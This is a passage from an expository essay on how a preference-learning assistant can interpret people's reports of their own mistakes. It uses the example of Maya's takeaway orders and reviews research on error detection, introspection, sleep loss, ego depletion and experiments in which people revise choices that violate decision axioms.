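People also tend to think they are less prone to biases than others are. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot (e.g. Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002; Scopelliti et al., 2015). According to Enke and colleagues, researchers typically describe a bias in words and ask participants to rate whether they or other people are more likely to fall for it. The size of the blind spot varies considerably between biases.

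These ratings measure a person's general opinion of themselves, so Maya could think herself unusually level-headed and still recognise every bad order. Enke and colleagues make a similar point about overconfidence, which they found on average in all 15 tasks. If everyone became ten points more confident, the difference in confidence between those who were right and those who were wrong would not change.

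A learner that asked Maya for percentages could correct for such a shift. If the learner instead waits for her to volunteer remarks, a flattering self-image works like a higher threshold. She reports fewer of her errors and also raises fewer false alarms, so her remarks become rarer but not necessarily less informative. The blind spot is therefore a less serious problem than people's lack of sensitivity to some biases, which the learner can't correct by adjusting for Maya's opinion of herself.

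### How a bias becomes a preference

Suppose Maya chooses one restaurant over another on 20 evenings because she has read three good reviews of it. All three repeat one blogger's opinion, but she treats them as three independent opinions, which is correlation neglect. The other restaurant would have suited her slightly better, but her dinners are pleasant, so she has no reason to call any of her choices a mistake. A learner that receives no complaints will attribute all 20 choices to her tastes and conclude that she prefers the first restaurant.

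The learner could assign a very high probability to this false conclusion. With the rates of 0.5 and 0.1 that it used for tired evenings, 20 silences would again divide the odds that she was choosing badly by about 127,000. But her silence is no evidence either way if her hit rate for this bias is no higher than her false-alarm rate. The learner therefore needs separate rates for each bias, and it can't estimate them for a bias it hasn't yet identified.

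People are also more likely to correct the errors they notice. In the eye-movement experiment, students responded more slowly on the trial after an error they had noticed (349 milliseconds) than after one they had missed (321 milliseconds). If Maya realises that tiredness affects her dinners, she may start keeping soup in the freezer without anyone's help. An assistant could probably help her more with the biases she hasn't noticed, which are the ones she says least about.

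### When incomplete reports are enough

This worry is smaller if, as Bernheim and colleagues argue, a test that misses many bad choices can still be useful when it rarely flags good ones. An analyst can use other tests to find some of the bad choices it missed. The key-pressing experiments seem to support this view, because people raised very few false alarms even when they missed most of their errors.

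However, whether a false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how common errors are. The students in the eye-movement experiment reported errors on 8.9 per cent of trials, and 83 per cent of those reports were right. If they had looked the wrong way on only 2 per cent of trials, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 31 per cent of their reports would have been right. A learner that removed every reported choice would then discard more correct choices than mistaken ones.

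Removing the reported errors can also increase an unnoticed bias's share of the evidence. Suppose Maya makes 100 choices, of which 30 are errors from a bias she notices 80 per cent of the time and 20 are errors from a bias she never notices. She never reports a correct choice as an error. After the learner removes the 24 errors she reports, 76 choices remain. Total errors have fallen from 50 to 26, but the unnoticed bias now accounts for about 26 per cent of the remaining choices, up from 20 per cent.

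The learner can accurately estimate how strong a bias is only if the reported errors also resemble the unreported ones. In the eye-movement experiment, the errors that students noticed were about a tenth larger on average than the ones they missed. If Maya notices only her worst orders, a learner that generalises from them will overestimate how much each error costs her.

So incomplete reports are useful when false alarms are rare compared with real errors and the learner doesn't treat silence as approval. To find biases people don't notice, the learner needs another kind of test, such as asking Maya what she believes about the restaurant and finding out that she thinks three people recommended it independently. Bernheim and colleagues tested this approach on tasks with objectively best answers, removing choices people made when they misunderstood the facts. The misunderstandings they found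 were good evidence of bad choices, but the approach missed a substantial fraction of the choices people could have improved.

### From right answers to matters of taste

A designer who applies one of these rates to Maya's dinners has to assume that she notices a bad dinner about as often as people noticed errors in the laboratory task it came from. But the share of errors that people reported ranged from 40 to 85 per cent across three simple tasks, and the relation between confidence and accuracy was positive for some of the 15 biases and negative for others. If the rates vary this much between tasks with right answers, a designer can't assume that any one of them applies where there is no agreed answer. Enke and colleagues also caution against treating their 15 tasks as representative of other sets of tasks.

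They also left out motivational biases, such as present bias (the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards), because they needed tasks with a clear right answer. This excludes the kind of bias that might explain why someone orders a takeaway after resolving at lunch not to. To measure how often people notice such errors, a researcher would first have to know which of those people's choices were errors, and a value learner uses people's statements about their mistakes because it lacks that information.

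People probably also report their errors more accurately in the laboratory than at home. Participants in the brightness task received a prompt after every response, learned whether their verdict was right, and lost money for false alarms. Maya gets no prompt and no feedback, so she may mention fewer of her errors. She also has a flatmate to apologise to, which gives her a reason to report errors she didn't make. If a designer took a false-alarm rate of 0.02 from the laboratory and kept a hit rate of 0.5, the learner would treat each remark as 25 times as likely after a bad order as after a good one. With the false-alarm rate of 0.3 considered earlier, the figure would be less than 2.

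Some economists have tried to identify errors in choices that have no right answer by building a closely similar task that has one. If people show the same pattern in both, the economists infer that the pattern is an error in both. Bernheim and colleagues examined this method, called pattern matching, in experiments with more than 4,000 participants on choices between gambles. These choices are partly a matter of taste, so they compared them with choices in similar-looking tasks that involved no risk and had an objectively best answer.

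People showed similar patterns in real gambles and risk-free tasks, including an apparent dislike of small risks. But some people had mistakenly thought that the risk-free tasks involved risk. When the researchers highlighted the absence of risk, or looked only at tasks that people had understood, the pattern remained strong for real gambles but became much weaker in the risk-free tasks. The resemblance came largely from confusion about the tasks, so it was poor evidence that people's choices between gambles were mistakes. The researchers also found that low confidence often meant different things in the two kinds of task, so a link between confidence and error measured in one kind may not hold in the other.

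A designer could stay closer to Maya's own life by looking for dinners that were mistakes under almost any assumption about what she wants. She might pay £14 for a curry that the same kitchen sells for £11 in another app, or order a dish she dislikes by tapping the wrong line. The learner could count how many of these obvious errors she mentions, and how often she complains about orders without one, which would count as false alarms. The false-alarm count would be less reliable, because an order without an obvious error may still have been a mistake. She may also notice a wasted £3 much more readily than an evening when she would have been happier cooking, so applying the measured rates to her other dinners would still require a normative assumption.

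## Testing the cause a person names

Hit rates and false-alarm rates apply only to the first half of Maya's remark, "I chose badly," which marks a single order as an error. The second half, "because I was tired," is a causal claim that also applies to evenings she has never mentioned. If tiredness made her choose badly on Tuesday, it probably does so on other tired evenings too. A learner that believes her will discount everything she chooses when tired and trust what she chooses when rested. It should check the claim first, because she can be right that an order was a mistake and wrong about what caused it.

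### The right mistake with the wrong cause

Suppose Maya really should have cooked on many of the evenings when she ordered, but her problem is getting home late. By eight o'clock she is so hungry that she orders before thinking about what is in the kitchen. Most of her late evenings are also tired ones, since long days at work cause both. Her 100 evenings might then look like this:

| | Home late | Home early |
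|---|---|---|
| Tired | 31 orders in 35 evenings (89%) | 1 order in 5 evenings (20%) |
| Rested | 8 orders in 9 evenings (89%) | 10 orders in 51 evenings (20%) |

The totals for tired and rested evenings are the same as before. But once the learner's predictions account for when she got home, adding whether she was tired doesn't improve them.

The false cause barely affects those predictions while Maya's life stays the same, because tiredness and lateness usually occur together. Then she changes jobs and gets home by six, but a neighbour's new baby keeps her awake at night. The learner predicts that she will order takeaway on 80 per cent of the evenings when she is tired, but she orders it on only 20 per cent.

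The learner is also wrong about her tastes. If she has good reasons to order on 20 per cent of evenings and lateness accounts for her other orders, about 78 per cent of her late orders are mistakes, including about 6 of the 8 she placed when she was late but rested. A learner that attributes her mistakes to tiredness counts all 8 as evidence that she likes takeaway, and it discounts her one order from an early, tired evening, which she had good reason to place.

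Even a correct cause doesn't explain every case. Maya would have placed about 12 of her 32 tired orders anyway, so when she blames tiredness for one of those 12, she is wrong about that order, even though tiredness does generally lead her to order more.

### Feeling tired and being impaired

People are poor judges of how much sleep loss affects them. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues showed this in a 2003 experiment with 48 healthy adults. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 35 of the adults to spend four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights in a row. The other 13 went without sleep for three days.

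The researchers measured attention by counting lapses, responses that take longer than half a second. In HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose*, Van Dongen says that people who slept enough had no more than one lapse in a ten-minute test, while those who slept less had up to 16. After two weeks, the six-hour group did as badly on attention and working memory as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, but the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline.

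The participants' own sleepiness ratings hardly reflected this. They rose by about one point over the two weeks, compared with more than two points after three days without sleep. The four-hour group felt no sleepier than the six-hour group.

Other experiments suggest that people notice the first short night and then partly stop noticing. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* reviews several. In most of them, people felt clearly sleepier after the first restricted night and their sleepiness rose only modestly after that, though Lo and colleagues found strong cumulative effects from the second night. Lapses can instead build up faster as the restriction continues. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people who slept five hours a night accumulated lapses more than two and a half times as fast in the second week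 as in the first. At six and a half hours, the rate barely changed.

If Maya is like these participants, she will say "I was tired" after her first bad night and may stop saying it by the tenth, when she is more impaired. A learner that identifies tired evenings from her remarks would label some of the worst ones "rested". It should record both how long she slept and how tired she felt, and treat them as two possible causes of her mistakes.

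The learner also can't assume that an average result applies to Maya. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people are consistently more vulnerable than others. Slow reactions are also very different from a poor choice of dinner. The experiments make it plausible that tiredness affects Maya's decisions, but they didn't test decisions about whether to cook.

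### Whether effort uses up self-control

Maya may mean something else by "tired". After a day of difficult work, people often say they have no willpower left, even when they slept well. This matches a hypothesis psychologists call ego depletion, that exerting self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. To test it, researchers give one group a demanding first task and another group an easier version, then compare their performance on a second task.

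An early meta-analysis of such experiments found a medium-sized effect, but later ones questioned whether it existed. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) therefore organised *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, in which 23 laboratories followed the same plan, published in advance, and found an effect close to zero. Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory* notes that the replication used a computerised procedure from a recent study because the organisers considered the original tasks too elaborate for so many laboratories. A defender of the theory could therefore say that the replication tested a weak version of it.

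Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested for depletion again in 36 laboratories in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Their planned analysis found no evidence of it, and the data were about four times as likely under no effect as under the alternative they had specified. When they included the participants they had excluded, they found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.08. A third replication, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), found a small effect on the task in which people have to look away from a flash.

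The table gives each effect as d, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15) |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10, or 0.16 without people who may have answered at random |

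Maya's jump from 30 to 80 per cent converts, by a standard formula for odds, to a d of about 1.2, more than seven times the largest figure in the table. If a day's work depletes her willpower no more than these tasks depleted the participants', depletion explains very little of her takeaway habit.

That assumption is doubtful, because a laboratory task is much shorter than a working day. In an unplanned analysis, Vohs and colleagues also found that the effect seemed larger in participants who reported more fatigue. Maya may still be right about tiredness, but the replications show that a familiar explanation, which many people would readily accept about themselves, can be much weaker than it sounds.

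### Causes that people invent

Maya could have come up with such an explanation without observing what went on in her head. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people asked why they did something usually consult a theory about what tends to cause what, and name a cause that seems plausible. Their answer is right only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

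Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers controlled the real cause. In one, Nisbett and Schachter gave people a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks and told them it would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that shocks normally cause. The researchers expected people to blame the pill for these symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. These people took four times as much current as those who could only blame the shocks. Yet only 3 of the 12 interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical participant suggested that he had got used to shocks from building radios when he was 13 or 14.

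Storms and Nisbett gave dummy pills to people with insomnia. They told one group that the pill would make them more alert, so that people could blame it for their restlessness. This group reported falling asleep 28 per cent faster than on earlier nights. Another group, told that the pill would relax them, took 42 per cent longer. When asked why they had slept better, people in the first group said that sleep came more easily later in the week, that an exam was over, or that things were improving with a girlfriend. Almost all of them insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

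In a much older experiment, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, he casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier first twirled a weight on a cord for some people, which was a useless hint. All of them said the useless hint had helped them and the real one hadn't.

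Tiredness is a noticeable and plausible cause, so Maya could be right under Nisbett and Wilson's theory. But the theory also implies that she would name tiredness after any bad order on an evening when she was tired, whether or not tiredness had influenced her. In that case, the learner can infer from "because I was tired" only that she was tired, which the sleep tracker has already recorded.

However, nobody who took the pill in these experiments could know how much current they would have accepted without it, and only the comparison between groups reveals its effect. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), avoids this limitation by documenting individuals giving reasons that can't be true.

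The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 such trials (13 per cent). The total was no more than 26 per cent even after the researchers had explained the trick and asked about it.

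Independent raters found the reasons people gave for these switched faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, a person might pick a blonde woman, receive the photograph of a dark-haired one and explain that they chose her for her dark hair. Other people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they received was solemn, so the real choice sometimes still affected the explanation. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a switch.

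The same thing happens with food. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues secretly swapped the jam or tea that people had just chosen and asked them to taste or smell it again and explain their choice. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

A learner can conclude from these experiments that a person may fit a confident, detailed reason to whatever is in front of them. Maya, for example, may be fitting her reason to the takeaway box and the bad night's sleep she has to explain at breakfast. The experiments don't establish that people usually invent their reasons. Johansson and colleagues describe that reading as radical, and they have no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if told to look for them.

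### Causes that people report well

More recent evidence suggests that people know their reasons for at least one kind of choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices.

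In two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. It averaged 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

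People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported whether they had used each of three common shortcuts, such as counting the attributes on which one home was better. About 17 per cent would have done so by chance.

To find out whether people were simply drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't infer, although the researchers accept that this knowledge might come from something other than introspection, such as a memory of similar choices.

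The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher.

People's accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured explained the difference, and neither did people's ratings of their own insight. A learner therefore can't find out how accurate Maya is by asking her.

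The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different causes.

| Kind of cause | Evidence | How well people report it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the options, set out in front of them | Morris and colleagues | Well on average |
| The rule they used to combine the features | Morris and colleagues | Better than chance, but often wrongly |
| An influence they don't notice or find implausible, such as a pill or a hint | Nisbett and Wilson | Badly |
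| The reason for one choice, when someone has switched the outcome | Johansson and colleagues | Often with a reason made up on the spot |

If Maya says, "I ordered because it was cheap," she is citing a feature of an option, as people did in the study of homes. But the researchers in that study made the task easier than it is in real life by showing every attribute in a table and telling people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

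Tiredness is a state she was in when she compared the dinners, not a feature of either one. Morris and colleagues didn't vary people's states, so in that respect tiredness is more like the pills than the kitchens. But unlike the pills, it is easy to notice, so the poor results for hidden influences may not apply to it. Neither side has tested a claim quite like hers, so the learner has to test it directly.

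### Testing the claim on Maya's evenings

The learner should first use her remark to predict what she orders on evenings it has no data on yet, and do the same with at least one rival cause. It needs a measure of tiredness that doesn't depend on what she orders, such as hours slept or a rating she gives at five in the afternoon. If she rated her tiredness the next morning, regret about a takeaway might make her remember being more tired than she was.

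Most evenings won't help much in telling whether tiredness or lateness leads Maya to order takeaway. When she is both tired and late, the chance that she orders is 80 per cent under the tiredness explanation and 89 per cent under the lateness explanation. When she is tired but home early, the chances are 80 and 20 per cent. If she orders on only one of the next five such evenings, that result is 64 times as likely under the lateness explanation. A learner should therefore look for the unusual evenings when one possible cause is present without the other.

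The learner can then compare evenings with and without tiredness that are otherwise alike. In the table of Maya's 100 evenings, the simple comparison shows a difference of 50 percentage points, which disappears when the learner compares late evenings only with other late evenings, and early with early. But the learner can match evenings only on things it has recorded. If unrecorded arguments with her flatmate make Maya both sleep badly and avoid the shared kitchen, tiredness will seem to cause takeaways even among evenings matched on lateness.

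An experiment can control for causes that nobody has recorded. Maya could agree to flip a coin each time she comes home tired to decide whether to nap before thinking about dinner, which is kinder than depriving her of sleep. Because the evenings are chosen at random, arguments and late meetings should be about equally common in both groups. If naps fully restored her and tiredness were the whole cause, she would order on about 6 of 20 evenings with a nap and 16 of 20 without, a difference that would be hard to miss. If naps lowered her rate only from 80 to 70 per cent, though, the learner would need nearly 300 evenings of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference.

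The nap isn't a perfect test, because it also delays dinner and she knows what it is for. If she believes that rested people cook, she may cook to act consistently with that belief. The learner could reduce her tiredness in another way, such as an earlier bedtime the night before, and see whether the result holds. It could also test lateness by getting her home early on randomly chosen days.

Morris and colleagues propose a related test of introspection, in which experimenters change how people choose in a way those people couldn't predict and see whether they can report the change. A learner could do this with Maya by asking her, after each evening in the trial, why she ordered. If she blames tiredness just as often on days when the experiment shows it made no difference, her explanations deserve little weight. If her explanations match the results, the learner has some reason to trust her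 about causes it can't vary.

Suppose that in the experiment she orders far less often after a nap. This shows that tiredness changes her choices, but the learner has measured only c + b, the combined effect of tiredness on her tastes and her bias. The effort account, in which tiredness gives her a real reason to order, predicts the drop just as well as the error account does.

More specific experiments can narrow down what tiredness does. For example, the assistant might leave a meal in the fridge that needs only five minutes in the oven. If Maya still orders on 80 per cent of tired evenings, the effort of cooking can't be the main reason. But she may enjoy a curry more when she is tired, which would again make ordering the right choice. Each experiment can rule out one way tiredness might change her decision, but the learner still needs a normative assumption to call the remaining change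 an error.

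## Showing people their inconsistent choices and asking for a verdict

So far the learner has had to wait for Maya to comment on a choice, and she may never comment on a bias that leaves her dinners pleasant. If two of a person's choices conflict with a principle they accept, an experimenter can instead show them the choices and the principle together and ask what they would like to change. A person who changes a choice has in effect labelled it an error, possibly one they had never noticed.

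Economists have tried this mainly with choices between lotteries, where decision theory provides precise principles called choice axioms. These axioms specify which choices are consistent with each other, not which lottery to pick, so an experimenter can find a conflict without knowing the person's tastes.

### Two choices that don't fit together

Suppose someone is offered $10 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, and takes the $10. The same person then chooses a 20 per cent chance of $13.50 over a 25 per cent chance of $10. People often choose this way, and each choice looks sensible on its own.

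But the second pair is the first pair with an extra draw in front of it, which pays nothing three times in four and otherwise gives the person the option they picked from the first pair. The extra draw turns the certain $10 into a 25 per cent chance of $10, and the 80 per cent chance of $13.50 into a 20 per cent chance. The independence axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never reverses the choice between them.

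Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, includes this axiom. Let u be the value the person puts on each prize, with u($0) = 0. Taking the certain $10 means u($10) > 0.8 u($13.50). Taking the second gamble means 0.25 u($10) < 0.2 u($13.50), and multiplying both sides by four gives u($10) < 0.8 u($13.50). No values for the prizes satisfy both inequalities.

Economists call this the common-ratio pattern, which is closely related to a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. It is ambiguous in the same way as Maya's takeaways. The person may give certainty too much weight, which is a bias in the planner. Or they may hate the thought of losing a sure $10, in which case they value certainty itself and the reward function should include it.

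Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard sets of axioms, once compared his choices with a principle he believed in, reversed one of his preferences, and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Experimenters have since tried to find out how many other people would do the same.

### Arguments that changed few minds

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, asked people to choose between lotteries like those Allais had used, then gave them written arguments for and against their choices. Few people changed their minds. The study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse repeated it with larger samples and real payments in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024) and a 2025 sequel. They also found that people often still violated the axiom after seeing the arguments.

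A participant who reads the argument and keeps both choices may have a good reason to reject the axiom, or may not have followed the argument. One who changes a choice to fit the axiom may do so only because they trust the experimenter. The arguments also concerned one problem at a time, so participants' responses couldn't show whether they accepted the axiom as a general principle.

### Endorse, choose, reconsider

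Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked 110 people, mostly students, about the principles first. Their experiment had three steps.

In the first, participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves. For example, if someone chose black over grey and grey over white, the transitivity rule would choose black over white for them. The researchers paid each participant for one decision drawn at random from the whole experiment, so accepting a bad rule could cost money.

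The rules included six "control axioms", each the reverse of a real one. The reverse of transitivity, for example, gives white to a person who picked black over grey and grey over white. Anyone who accepts rules to please the experimenter or to save effort should accept these too. On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each real axiom, and 11 per cent accepted each reversed one.

In the second step, participants chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations of such rules. In the third, they saw every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. In one such conflict, a participant might choose a 40 per cent chance of $6 over a 20 per cent chance of $10 when these were the only options, but choose the $10 gamble when the list also included a 20 per cent chance of $7, which is plainly worse than the $10 gamble. Participants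 could change either choice, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

| Axiom | Accepted the rule | Of those, violated it at least once | Conflicts settled by changing lottery choices | By dropping the rule | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: a rejected option shouldn't affect the choice among the rest | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance: take the lottery that is at least as likely to beat every amount | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
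| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence: mixing in a third lottery shouldn't reverse a choice | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that both lotteries share shouldn't reverse a choice | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency: the same choice should get the same answer | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

(In the remaining conflicts, people changed both the rule and the lotteries, or changed the lotteries and were still inconsistent. The violation rates aren't comparable across rows, because the number and difficulty of the questions varied.)

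Across all 468 conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices in 47 per cent, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and changed neither in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in that 47 per cent as mistakes. They argue that people who can see the rule and their own choices together have more information than before, so the revised choices better express what they want.

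People who accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who declined it, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was the same in three later experiments. A learner therefore can't tell from people's choices which axioms they accept, which is an advantage of asking them, provided the answers mean something.

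### Revising towards a bad rule

The reversed rules provide a check on the 47 per cent figure. When participants had accepted a reversed rule and their lottery choices conflicted with it, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 20 per cent of cases. If changing a choice to fit an accepted rule shows that the original choice was a mistake, then these original choices were mistakes too, even though the reversed rules were designed to be unattractive.

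In terms of the earlier report model, the 20 per cent is a rough false-alarm rate. If people revise 20 per cent of sound choices and every mistaken one, a 47 per cent revision rate means that about 34 per cent of the violations were mistakes. If they revise only 60 per cent of their mistakes, the figure is about 68 per cent. The experiment does not provide a hit rate (the share of mistakes that people revise), so there is no basis for choosing between these figures.

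The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the few people who accepted reversed rules may have been unusually confused or compliant. Nielsen and Rehbeck checked this by looking only at people who had accepted both an axiom and its reverse. This group changed lottery choices in 40 per cent of conflicts with the real axioms and 19 per cent of conflicts with the reversed ones, so differences between the people who accepted each kind of rule don't fully explain the gap.

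For independence, though, the difference disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with a larger sample of 500 people. Of these, 75 per cent accepted independence and 25 per cent accepted its reverse. Participants changed their lottery choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and 31 per cent of conflicts with its reverse. If a learner used these revisions as labels, they would provide as much evidence that people wanted to break the axiom as that they wanted to keep it.

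Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original laboratory data one axiom at a time, accounting for repeated observations from each person. People revised significantly more often towards the real axiom than towards its reverse for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The other four comparisons don't rule out a difference. For instance, only 5 per cent of participants accepted the reverse of consistency, which left almost no data to compare.

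They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Among those who accepted and violated the real axiom, the average person corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The difference is clear, but both figures were higher in the original laboratory experiment, at 71 and 17 per cent. The share of violations that a learner would label as mistakes for this axiom was therefore more than two-thirds lower online. In the new sample, 51 per cent of people also accepted the reversed rule, which suggests that many hadn't thought much about what they were accepting.

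### Mistakes that people decline to correct

It would help to know how often people revise a choice that really was a mistake. The dominance questions come close to providing this, because one lottery is better on any ordinary view of money. The lotteries in the last of the four questions, which Nielsen and Rehbeck list in their appendix, were:

- A: a 21 per cent chance of $0.50, an 18 per cent chance of $13 and a 61 per cent chance of $16.
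- B: a 1 per cent chance of $0.50, a 19 per cent chance of $4 and an 80 per cent chance of $16.

Lottery B gives a better chance of reaching every amount above $0.50 and is worth $1.36 more on average. But someone comparing the lotteries line by line will notice that the middle prize is $13 in A and only $4 in B. Thirty-two people who had accepted the dominance rule chose A. After seeing the conflict, 8 of them switched to B, 7 dropped the rule and 17 changed nothing. By contrast, of the 18 people whose choices shifted when the 20 per cent chance of $7 was added to the list, 15 corrected the inconsistency.

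If choosing A was an error, the procedure detected it in 25 per cent of cases, even though the participants had endorsed the relevant principle, could see the conflict and stood to gain by switching. Leaving a choice unchanged, like Maya's silence, is therefore not a sign of approval. The differences between axioms may depend as much on how easily people can see a conflict as on how much they care about it.

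Bayle and colleagues similarly note that people were least likely to revise violations of dominance, independence and branch independence, which the experiment presented using mixtures of lotteries that people find hard to evaluate. Yet they also conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. A person who rejects independence wants to keep choosing the certain $10 and the long shot, while a person who can't follow the explanation might want to change if someone explained it better. A learner would need to treat these two people differently, even though both leave their choices unchanged.

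Simpler presentation does seem to help. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back for a second session two to four weeks later. The researchers used only probabilities of 25 and 50 per cent, and split the independence axiom into six small steps, each of which requires the same answer to two descriptions of a decision. In one step, students chose between two investments shown as a sequence of risks, and later between the same two with the risks already multiplied out. About 26 per cent of the students who returned had answered the two versions differently at first.

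When two answers conflicted, the students saw both and said whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. They could then change their choices. Among the students who attended both sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible cases at the start to 8.4 per cent at the end of the second session. Intransitive choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of the possible cases.

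This looks much more favourable to the axioms than Slovic and Tversky's work, even though the six steps together cover the independence axiom that their participants declined to follow. But a person can agree with each small step and still dislike the conclusion. The students considered the steps one at a time, so their revisions don't show how they would have responded to the whole argument at once.

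### A redesign with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the axioms look too appealing, because a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one and coloured circles don't show why anyone might want to break it. They removed the reversed rules, called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let participants reconsider all their choices about an axiom together, whether or not any of them conflicted with it.

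They also chose lotteries that people might have a reason to get "wrong". In one problem, a single random draw decided the outcome of both lotteries:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. The first has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least €9 and the second has a 58 per cent chance, so the first dominates. But someone who takes the first has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might knowingly take the second. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the regret belongs in the reward function.

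Without the reversed rules, acceptance varied much more. Of the 237 participants in the main experiment, 83 per cent accepted dominance, 68 per cent transitivity, 54 per cent consistency and 40 per cent branch independence. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still violating it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional.

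Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom, which leaves out those most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share counted as intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only those who first accepted the axiom |
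|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

However, including everyone means that a participant who declines an axiom, violates it and then clicks through the revision screens without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. They may have declined because they like making their own choices, or because they expected to follow the axiom anyway. Herweg and colleagues considered whether tiredness could explain their result and pointed out that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of the mistaken ones. But in the other 71 per cent of intentional cases, people ended with the view of the axiom they started with, so inaction could still account for many of them.

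The lotteries' on-screen layout affected people's choices more than their verdicts. The researchers gave another 112 participants Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer layout, which doesn't show how the two lotteries' outcomes are linked. None of them violated dominance, because the better lottery was obvious. For the other three axioms, between 71 and 87 per cent of the clear violations were still intentional.

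### Why else people might revise

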